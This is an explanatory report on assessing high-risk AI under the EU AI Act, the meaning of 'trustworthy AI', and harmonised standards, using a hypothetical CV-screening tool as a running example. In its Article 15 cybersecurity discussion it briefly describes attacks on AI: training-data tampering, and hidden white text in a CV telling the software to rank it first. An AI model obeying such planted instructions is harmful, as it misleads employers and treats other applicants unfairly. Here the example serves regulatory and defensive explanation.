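# Assessing and Certifying Trustworthy AI under EU Regulation

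## Background: AI as a regulated product in the EU

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence as a product, much as it regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker must show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it. The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. It applies to "AI systems", meaning machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most of these systems are subject to few or no requirements. High-risk AI systems, a smaller group, must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates whether a product meets specified requirements. The Act's purpose is to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*.

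### How the EU regulates products

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the EU's method of regulating AI as a product to the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU rules from 2008. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body. The framework includes a template for product laws, with shared definitions, duties for manufacturers and a range of assessment procedures to choose from. EU legislators draw on this template for laws on products such as lifts and toys, and they drew on it again for the AI Act.

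Under EU law on protective equipment, an essential requirement for a child's bicycle helmet is that it absorbs enough of a blow to prevent injury. The law leaves the measurable limit and the test method to a European standard. A laboratory fits the helmet onto a metal head with a sensor inside, drops it so that it hits a steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, and checks that the deceleration stays within 250 times gravity. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a manufacturer who follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the helmet meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they then have to prove by other means that the helmet meets those requirements.

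The next step is to assess conformity. The manufacturer can do this alone for ordinary sunglasses, but for a helmet it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the helmet. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, not an award from an authority, and the manufacturer is responsible for it. Once the helmet is on sale, market surveillance authorities can take samples from shops, test them again, and order a withdrawal or a recall.

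People use the terms testing, inspection, certification and accreditation loosely. Testing determines a property by a fixed procedure. The laboratory drops the helmet and reports 212 g, without having to judge whether parents should buy it. Inspection involves looking and judging, as when an inspector examines whether the chin strap could slip or whether a factory batch matches the approved design. Certification is an independent body's written statement, after it reviews the test reports and design documents, that this model of helmet meets the requirements. Accreditation concerns the assessors and not the helmet, so an accredited laboratory can still report that a helmet fails. A national accreditation body examines the laboratory or the certifier and formally finds it competent for a given task. Each member state has one such body, which is a non-profit public authority.

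This framework may change soon. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the Commission was reviewing the framework together with the rules on standardisation and market surveillance, under the heading "European product act".

Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act sets out the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A helmet standard can limit the acceleration reaching the head to 250 g, but there is no agreed equivalent for software that ranks people. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination alongside health and safety, which is unusual for product law. Much of the difficulty in assessing AI comes from this wider aim and the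 lack of agreed thresholds.

### The risk tiers

The AI Act refers throughout to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity.

Obligations under the AI Act depend on a system's level of risk, and the European Commission distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems come next, followed by limited-risk systems, where the main duty is to inform people, for example that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves the remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk, largely unregulated.

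General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, fall outside the AI Act's risk tiers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), explains that a separate chapter regulates these models according to their capabilities.

The EU bans the most harmful uses of AI and requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system's risk class depends on its use and indicates little about how advanced it is. For example, a simple statistical model that sorts job applicants can be high-risk, while a far more capable model that writes birthday poems is not.

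### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the AI Act contains both routes. The first, Article 6(1), relies on existing product law and applies when two conditions are met, as set out in *Article 6* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law. The AI system must be a product, or the intended safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment under the same law. Software that steers a surgical robot is a typical example.

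The second condition makes the AI's risk class depend on an earlier decision about whether a manufacturer could assess the product containing it without outside help. Jacobs and colleagues object that the resulting classification does not properly account for risks specific to AI. The objection is persuasive because legislators had mechanical and electrical dangers in mind when they made that decision.

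Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements become part of the product's assessment. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and the sectoral laws are to include corresponding requirements later. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act and moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

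The same amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because EU legislators feared that the old one covered systems whose risks did not justify inclusion. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify. The amendment also changed the second condition, which a product no longer meets if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference.

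However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. Suppose a gas boiler contains AI that learns when the household wants hot water. Its purpose is convenience, which would not make it a safety component, but it becomes one if a fault in the software could make the burner overheat. Classifying the AI therefore requires an engineering analysis of what happens when the software fails, as well as the manufacturer's stated purpose.

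The second route, Article 6(2), has nothing to do with physical products. It covers the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

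Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, does preparatory work for an assessment, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment. An Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data, for instance to predict their performance at work or their reliability.

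The provider, which would have to pay for any assessment, initially decides whether an Annex III system is high-risk and therefore needs one. A provider that concludes the system is not high-risk must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasoning to authorities on request.

### An example: a CV-screening tool

Brenmark, a hypothetical firm with forty employees in Ghent, is developing software for employers who receive more job applications than their recruiters can read. The software compares each CV with the job description, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. Its model was trained on several years of past applications and hiring outcomes. The recruiter decides whom to interview and is free to ignore the ranking. Brenmark is the provider, and the employers who buy licences are the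 deployers. Brenmark plans to start sales in spring 2028.

The tool is clearly high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI systems for the recruitment or selection of people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples from its draft guidelines, describes nearly the same product, a matching tool that turns CVs into scores, rankings and shortlists. Recruiters in that example can also override the output, but the Commission still counts the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the rankings of candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. Scoring applicants from their personal data is also almost certainly profiling, in which case Brenmark cannot use any of the exceptions.

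Some other recruitment software is not classed as high-risk. In the Commission's examples, tools that verify an applicant's bar membership or schedule interviews are exempt because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside Annex III altogether because the employer is not involved.

Two of the examples are hard to reconcile. A tool that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while one that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches databases and returns a shortlist is high-risk. But a recruiter with a good searchable database can produce a shortlist in a minute. If Brenmark removed the scores and sold only the database, it could probably claim the exemption, and the employers might go on screening in much the same way.

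Brenmark could not avoid the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the AI Act defines by the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation taken together. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an exclusion is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But a court seems unlikely to be more lenient towards a provider whose brochure shows ranked applicants.

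Under the AI Act, a system of this kind undergoes internal control, a conformity assessment the provider carries out itself. No notified body will review Brenmark's tool unless Brenmark asks one to.

### The AI Omnibus and the dates now in force

Under the original AI Act, Brenmark's duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Preparations fell behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Member states were late setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due on 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May.

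Providers therefore faced a deadline for demonstrating conformity without a harmonised standard to follow and, in some countries, without an authority to consult. In the recitals to the AI Omnibus, EU legislators gave these delays as the reason for postponing the deadline and wrote that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected".

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox dates the agreement in principle on the new deadlines to 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules it postponed would have started to apply.

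| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Notified bodies (Chapter III, Section 4); general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including Chapter III, Section 5, and market surveillance | 2 August 2026 |
| The ninth prohibition | 2 December 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

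The AI Omnibus postpones only part of the AI Act. Under the amended Article 113, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III: the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. Section 4, on notified bodies, has applied since August 2025, so member states can already designate assessors. Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration, has applied since August 2026. The procedures are therefore already in law, but no provider is required to go through one yet.

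The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards organisations had published one standard, on quality management systems, which are the documented policies and procedures a provider uses to keep its systems compliant. The others were still in development, so the requirements could take effect in December 2027 before all the standards are ready, which is the problem the postponement was meant to solve.

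Even then, the rules will not apply to every high-risk system on sale. The amended Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. The European Union's legislators clarified that if a provider lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date, it may keep selling more units without any new certification. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

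Brenmark's launch in spring 2028 is too late for this relief. A competitor that first sells a similar tool in November 2027 qualifies for as long as it leaves the design unchanged. An employer looking for CV software in 2029 may therefore find both tools legally on sale, though only Brenmark's has undergone a conformity assessment.

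## What "trustworthy AI" means in EU policy and law

The requirements that Brenmark's CV-screening tool must meet in 2028 began as ethical advice. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines and make policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recounts this in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019.

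Under the Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents them, explains that robustness has a social side as well as a technical one. A developer cannot do much with three adjectives, so the group broke them down. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes the steps. The group named four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them:

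- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for failures
- privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and looks after the quality of all data
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and get explanations suited to them
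- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, is accessible to everyone, and its developer involves those it concerns
- societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and is sustainable
- accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress

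The Guidelines had no legal force. They came with a list of questions for developers, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. After a survey and interviews, the group published a revised version in July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). ALTAI is a self-assessment checklist, available as a web tool and a PDF.

The Commission made the case for binding rules in its 2020 White Paper on AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) sets out the Commission's reasoning. The Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI in Europe. It expected regulation to create an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications. It also considered it essential that public services, especially in health care and transport, start using AI rapidly.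 In this argument, trust matters mostly because it leads to sales and use, and the Commission proposed to earn it by protecting people from harm.

Article 1 of the AI Act keeps both aims. The law is meant to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and, at the same time, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard. The Act acknowledges the expert group's influence in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements and invites developers to put them into practice.

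Article 3 of the Act defines some seventy terms, but "trustworthy" is not one of them. Its legal meaning has to come from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The recitals support this reading, since they present conformity assessment as the means to a high level of trustworthiness. For practical purposes, then, a high-risk system is legally trustworthy if it meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2.

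### What a provider has to do

The AI Omnibus postponed those requirements but changed little of their content. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that Articles 9 to 15 remain close to the 2024 wording, apart from some relief for smaller companies and a broader permission to use sensitive data to counter bias.

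Article 9 requires risk management for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, and takes measures to address them. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and revise the analysis as data from real use come in. Brenmark might find that its model marks down career breaks, which would lower the ranking of applicants who had stayed at home with children. It might also foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top ten CVs and reject the rest.

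Brenmark must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control any risk it cannot remove. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Brenmark therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could have fixed the problem in the design. Before selling the tool, it must also test it against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. This includes a bias against older applicants that the model learned from old hiring records, but not an employer's own general dislike of them.

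Those records fall under Article 10, on data. The provider must know where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps they have. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system, and as free of errors as possible. They must also suit the place of use, so Brenmark needs to reassess a model trained only on applications in Flanders before selling it in Portugal. The provider must also state what the data are supposed to measure. Brenmark uses past hiring outcomes as a sign of who was suitable for the job, but they show only whom recruiters chose.

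Article 10 also obliges the provider to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to correct them. Brenmark cannot check whether the tool ranks disabled applicants lower without knowing who is disabled, but EU data protection law gives health data special protection. Article 4a allows providers to process such data for this purpose if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be adequate. Providers must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them after correcting the bias.

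Article 11 requires the provider to demonstrate in technical documentation that the system meets the requirements. The provider must prepare this documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date and, under Article 18, retain it for ten years. A company of Brenmark's size may use a simplified form. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the deployer can trace what happened when something goes wrong. If an applicant complains in March about a rejection in January, the log should show which version of the model produced the score. The Act does not require that entry, but the log would be of little help without it.

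Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metric used to measure it, when accuracy may drop, and the known risks. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, an employer who buys Brenmark's tool should learn from the instructions whether a score of 80 means anything more than ranking above someone with 70.

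Article 14 makes human oversight partly a matter of design. Brenmark must build the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stop it, and disregard or reverse its scores. Recruiters must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Letting them ignore the ranking therefore meets only part of the requirement. If the software shows a number and a green tick with no reasons, recruiters can reject the score but can't assess the reasoning behind it.

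Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors and inconsistencies, such as a two-column CV that the software reads in the wrong order. If the system continues to learn after sale, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which the system's own biased outputs become its training data. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that lead the model into a mistake. For example, an applicant might add invisible white text to a CV telling the software to rank it first.

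The preceding articles describe the AI system, but Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, changes to the product, incident reports and contact with authorities, as well as an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what. A small firm may do this on a smaller scale than a multinational, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

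### What became binding and what did not

Ferrario reads the requirements for high-risk systems as implementing the expert group's seven requirements. The two sets correspond only loosely, and some parts of the Guidelines were not carried over.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main binding rules for high-risk systems | What Articles 9 to 17 leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Helping affected people make their own informed decisions |
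| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, beside data protection law | Little, since data protection law applies in full |
| Transparency | Articles 11, 12 and 13 | Explanations for affected people |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 on bias; Article 16 on accessibility | Involving stakeholders in the design |
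| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | Nearly everything |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 | Redress for affected people |

The omissions reflect a difference in scope. The Guidelines cover everyone whom an AI system concerns, while Articles 9 to 17 regulate dealings between a provider, its customers and the authorities. The difference is clearest in the transparency requirement. The expert group wanted explanations adapted to whoever receives them, including rejected applicants, but Article 13 requires the provider to inform the employer. Applicants do have some rights elsewhere in the Act. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86 entitles them to have the deployer explain certain decisions. However, a provider can pass its conformity assessment without speaking to any applicants.

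The Act made environmental and social well-being voluntary. Under Article 95, the authorities encourage codes of conduct for providers and deployers, which can cover energy-efficient programming, environmental impact, inclusive design and other elements of the Guidelines. The binding text deals with the environment only in a limited way. The instructions for use must state what computing resources the system needs, and serious harm to the environment counts as a serious incident. The Act therefore covers a toxic spill caused by AI in a chemical plant, but it does not require a provider to work out how much electricity its model consumes. This limit is understandable in a product law, since an inspector can examine a CV tool for bias but could hardly tell from the tool whether automated recruitment makes society better off.

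### The words the law leaves open

The Act sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, and Articles 9 to 15 set none for bias or risk. Data must be "sufficiently representative" and systems "as resilient as possible". Residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges this. For a system under internal control, like Brenmark's, the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority does so only if it investigates later.

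The legislators argued over how strict this test should be. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", whereas Parliament wanted the test to consider what is "reasonably" acceptable, according to a research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Suppose Brenmark finds that applicants over 55 score four points lower on average than equally qualified younger ones, and that retraining would halve the gap but cost half a year's revenue. Read literally, the Commission's wording would require Brenmark to retrain because retraining is possible. A test of reasonableness would let it weigh the cost against the benefit. The summarised paper favours Parliament's approach because it fits better with a proportionate regulatory burden.

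The adopted text contains some of each. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. The word "reasonably" appears in the paragraph on which risks Article 9 covers, but not in the one on which risks are acceptable. Another paragraph tells providers to strike an "appropriate balance" among their measures. A court could reach either result for Brenmark under this text.

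Open wording has a good defence. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a miss rate accepted in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. No single figure could suit both, and the Act covers uses as different as exams and border control. Article 8 gives some guidance by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. But the state of the art only shows what others have achieved. If every CV tool on the market disadvantaged older applicants to the same degree, Brenmark's would be no worse than average, but still not fair.

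Ferrario similarly criticizes the recitals for mentioning "high" levels of trustworthiness without giving a way to calculate a level from its components. He proposes a function that combines accuracy, fairness and the other components into one score that can be tracked over time. This would make systems easier to compare, but someone would have to set the weights, and so decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for how much fairness. The term "appropriate" leaves that question unanswered, and fewer people would notice the judgment if it were made in a formula's weights.

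### Trust and trustworthiness

The White Paper argues that trustworthy AI leads to trust and that trust leads to use, but these are separate things. Trust is an attitude. One common definition, cited by Laux and colleagues, is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party while unsure of that party's intentions. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, so people can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does.

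Legislators can use audits and penalties to enforce trustworthiness to some extent, but they cannot order people to trust. Efforts to prove trustworthiness may even increase mistrust. Laux and colleagues recall that the United Kingdom introduced detailed annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments to make research more transparent, but public mistrust of scientists and drug companies seems to have grown. Distrust can also be sensible. For example, a group that recruiters have long discriminated against has some reason to doubt a certificate that everyone else accepts.

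*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), an essay on the Act, observes that the law promotes trustworthy AI without any explicit policy goal concerning human trust. This may be a gap in the policy, but it is probably an advantage in the law, because providers could have met a goal of increasing trust by persuading people. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which people trusted an AI-assisted care plan more when they knew that a human remained involved in the decision. They warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence on the outcome. A provider could exploit this by offering a means of human oversight that nobody uses.

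The research does not justify the White Paper's confidence that regulation will raise trust and that trust will raise use. Laux and colleagues searched two databases in April 2022 for work on trust and AI in the public sector and ended up with 33 empirical papers. They report that none of these had EU citizens as participants. The results depended heavily on the service. In one study, people trusted a chatbot on waste sorting more readily than one on parental support.

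### The charge that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues mainly argue that the legislators equated the trustworthiness of an AI system with the acceptability of its risks. They wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the passages they rely on have close counterparts in the law as adopted. The law prohibits practices with unacceptable risks and allows high-risk systems to go on sale if their residual risk is acceptable. Conformity assessment, which checks whether that risk is acceptable, is supposed to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

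Laux and colleagues criticise the Act for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, and the Act leaves it to experts, mostly those of the developer, who has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. The people who bear the risk have no part in it. The conflation also makes trustworthiness look like a yes-or-no property fixed at launch, whereas Laux and colleagues think developers and the institutions using AI have to keep earning it through controls, communication and accountability. They also see the policy as circular. Research on risk finds that people accept a technology's risks more readily when they trust the institutions that regulate it. If the trust causes the acceptance, the Act cannot generate trust by declaring risks acceptable, because people would need to trust the Act first.

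The argument is less convincing about timing than about who judges. Article 9 requires risk management and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and providers must monitor their systems after sale. The Commission's proposal already contained similar duties. The provider's obligations continue after the conformity assessment, even though the assessment ends in a yes or a no, as it does for helmets.

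Acceptable risk is one of several requirements in the Act, so the Act does not quite equate it with trustworthiness. If Brenmark's tool posed hardly any risk but kept no logs, it would still fail under Article 12. Acceptable risk carries more weight than the other requirements, though, because Article 8 tells providers to take their risk management into account when meeting them. How much logging or explanation is enough depends on what the provider thinks could go wrong, so an optimistic risk analysis also reduces what the other articles require.

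The objection about who judges acceptability is as strong as it was in 2021. Brenmark will decide whether a four-point disadvantage for older applicants is acceptable while investors wait for the launch, and older applicants will have no part in the decision. The expert group's Guidelines do not support a purer idea of trustworthiness, because they also use the language of acceptability, referring to preventing "unacceptable harm" and to trade-offs that are not "ethically acceptable". However, the Guidelines included a role for the people concerned, which the binding requirements lack.

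Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports a similar criticism from health care, where trust depends on relationships among patients, doctors and regulators that a focus on risk does not capture. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, also discuss health but view the Act more favourably. They argue that societies divide the labour of investigation because nobody has time to investigate everything they depend on. In their view, the Act's requirements serve as proxies, or visible signs that replace a full investigation, and trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement of providers, deployers and authorities. This answers part of the criticism, since proxies are unavoidable. Patients already use a doctor's diploma as a proxy, but the diploma comes from a university, while for most Annex III systems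 the corresponding proxy comes from the provider itself.

### Can software be trustworthy at all?

Many philosophers would say that the discussion of trustworthy AI starts from a mistake, because they distinguish reliance from trust, which requires something more. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on honesty in AI systems, follows the philosopher Richard Holton in defining reliance as acting on the supposition that something will do what one expects. On Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which Ferrario adopts, to trust a person to do something is to believe that she has committed herself to doing it and to rely on her to keep that commitment.

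One view is that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no motives and makes no commitments. In the same way, a helmet that cracks in a fall has failed the cyclist but has not betrayed him, whereas a shopkeeper who knew about the crack and sold it anyway has. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) illustrates the disagreement with the example of a financial adviser. People trust a human adviser to act in their interest. The expert group held that they could also trust an AI in the same job, but the philosopher Mark Ryan disagreed.

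*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that calling an AI system trustworthy amounts to calling it reliable. It concludes that the EU expert group's pursuit of trustworthy AI, however valuable, rests on a "notable conceptual misunderstanding", and proposes renaming the goal "reliable AI". The underlying practical concern is that patients who come to depend on software instead of doctors may lose a valuable relationship. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to think of machines as human.

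*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) acknowledges that danger but still uses "trust" in a broader sense, partly because people ordinarily do. Ferrario stays closer to Hawley and treats a system as worthy of trust if it upholds the commitments in its documentation about accuracy, fairness and so on. The philosophers Simion and Kelp go further and hold that a tool can itself have the kind of obligations that trustworthiness requires. *Honesty and Its Limits* does not accept this view.

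Ferrario's version is a bigger concession than it seems. When Brenmark promises a certain accuracy in its documentation, the commitment is real, but it is made by the company, not the software, and the company will have to answer for it.

### Reliance on the system, trust in the company

This suggests a way for the law to avoid the dispute. An employer who buys Brenmark's tool needs good reasons both to rely on the software and to trust the firm that made it. Another summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute splits "trust in AI" in the same way, into relying on the system to behave as expected and trusting its developers not to exploit people's confidence in them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, likewise treats reliance as behaviour, which people may show with little or no trust in the system.

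This is a good answer to the philosophers. The words "trust" and "trustworthy" do not occur in Articles 9 to 17. Article 14 describes the human overseer's attitude as relying, and warns against relying too much. Articles 9 to 15 give the employer grounds for relying on the product. Article 17 gives some grounds for trusting the company, which signs a declaration of conformity and so makes a commitment in Hawley's sense, something a company can do even if software cannot. Ho and Caals make a similar point about hospitals. A patient may find a hospital's procedures flawless and still say she doesn't trust it, because she suspects that the staff do not care about patients or will not follow the procedures, and her statement makes sense.

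Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would not change any duty in these articles, but "reliable" would be too weak a word. A CV tool that always places women below equally qualified men is extremely reliable in the everyday sense. The Act demands more than consistency, and "trustworthy", despite its faults, at least suggests that.

The reply is weaker against Laux and colleagues, because reliance is justified only if the grounds for it are good. Ho and Caals cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that sensible trust depends on evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. The employer will have Brenmark's instructions for use, which give the accuracy that Brenmark measured. The evidence is in the technical documentation, which goes to authorities and notified bodies, and Article 11 gives customers no right to see it. Compliance with Article 17 shows that the firm has procedures,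 which is some evidence of competence but very little of honesty. Beyond Brenmark's word, the employer's grounds for reliance are the chance that an authority will ask for the documentation and the trouble Brenmark would be in if it were false. The strength of those grounds depends on how often authorities ask.

Reliance also describes the employer's position much better than the applicant's. She did not choose the tool, and she is subjected to it because she may not be able to get the job otherwise. An accurate ranking may satisfy the employer who pays for it, but she has reason to care about errors he would never notice, such as the good candidate ranked 140th. Laux and colleagues want impartial intermediaries to examine systems on behalf of people in this kind of situation, who cannot do so themselves. They add that these intermediaries must be independent of the developers who pay their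 fees. Under internal control, Brenmark's tool can go on sale without being examined by such an intermediary.

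## Harmonised standards: how legal duties become checkable criteria

EU product laws have left technical details to European standards since 1985, when a policy called the New Approach limited legislation to essential requirements. Standards could therefore supply the figures that the AI Act does not specify. But the only harmonised standard cited for the Act so far covers how a provider organises its work, and lets the provider decide how well the software should perform.

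### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. In 2025 the Commission replaced its 2023 request for AI standards, which predated the Act, with one that fits the final law. The new request, C(2025) 3871, went to CEN and CENELEC and expires on 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, including a few outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The two organisations must report to the Commission every six months, partly on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

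CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The European Commission described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials attend meetings as observers and explain the law, but they neither vote nor draft. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

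When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment. The committee revises the text, and the members then hold a formal vote to accept or reject it without further changes.

The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its own request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests should be reproducible, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law. Avoiding interpretation is reasonable in a standard for helmets, but it is harder to see how a committee could specify "appropriate" accuracy for an AI system without interpreting the word.

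If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only then. Parliament and the member states can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Suppose a market surveillance authority asks Brenmark in 2029 to show that its tool meets Article 10. If Brenmark followed a cited standard on bias, the authority presumes that the tool complies and needs evidence to conclude otherwise. If Brenmark used its own method, it has to explain why that method satisfies the law. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Annex ZA of the standard matches its clauses to the requirements they are meant to cover, and Brenmark must show in some other way that it meets the remaining requirements.

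### EN 18286, the first standard cited

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public enquiry in October 2025. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, the members' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that the Commission cited the standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

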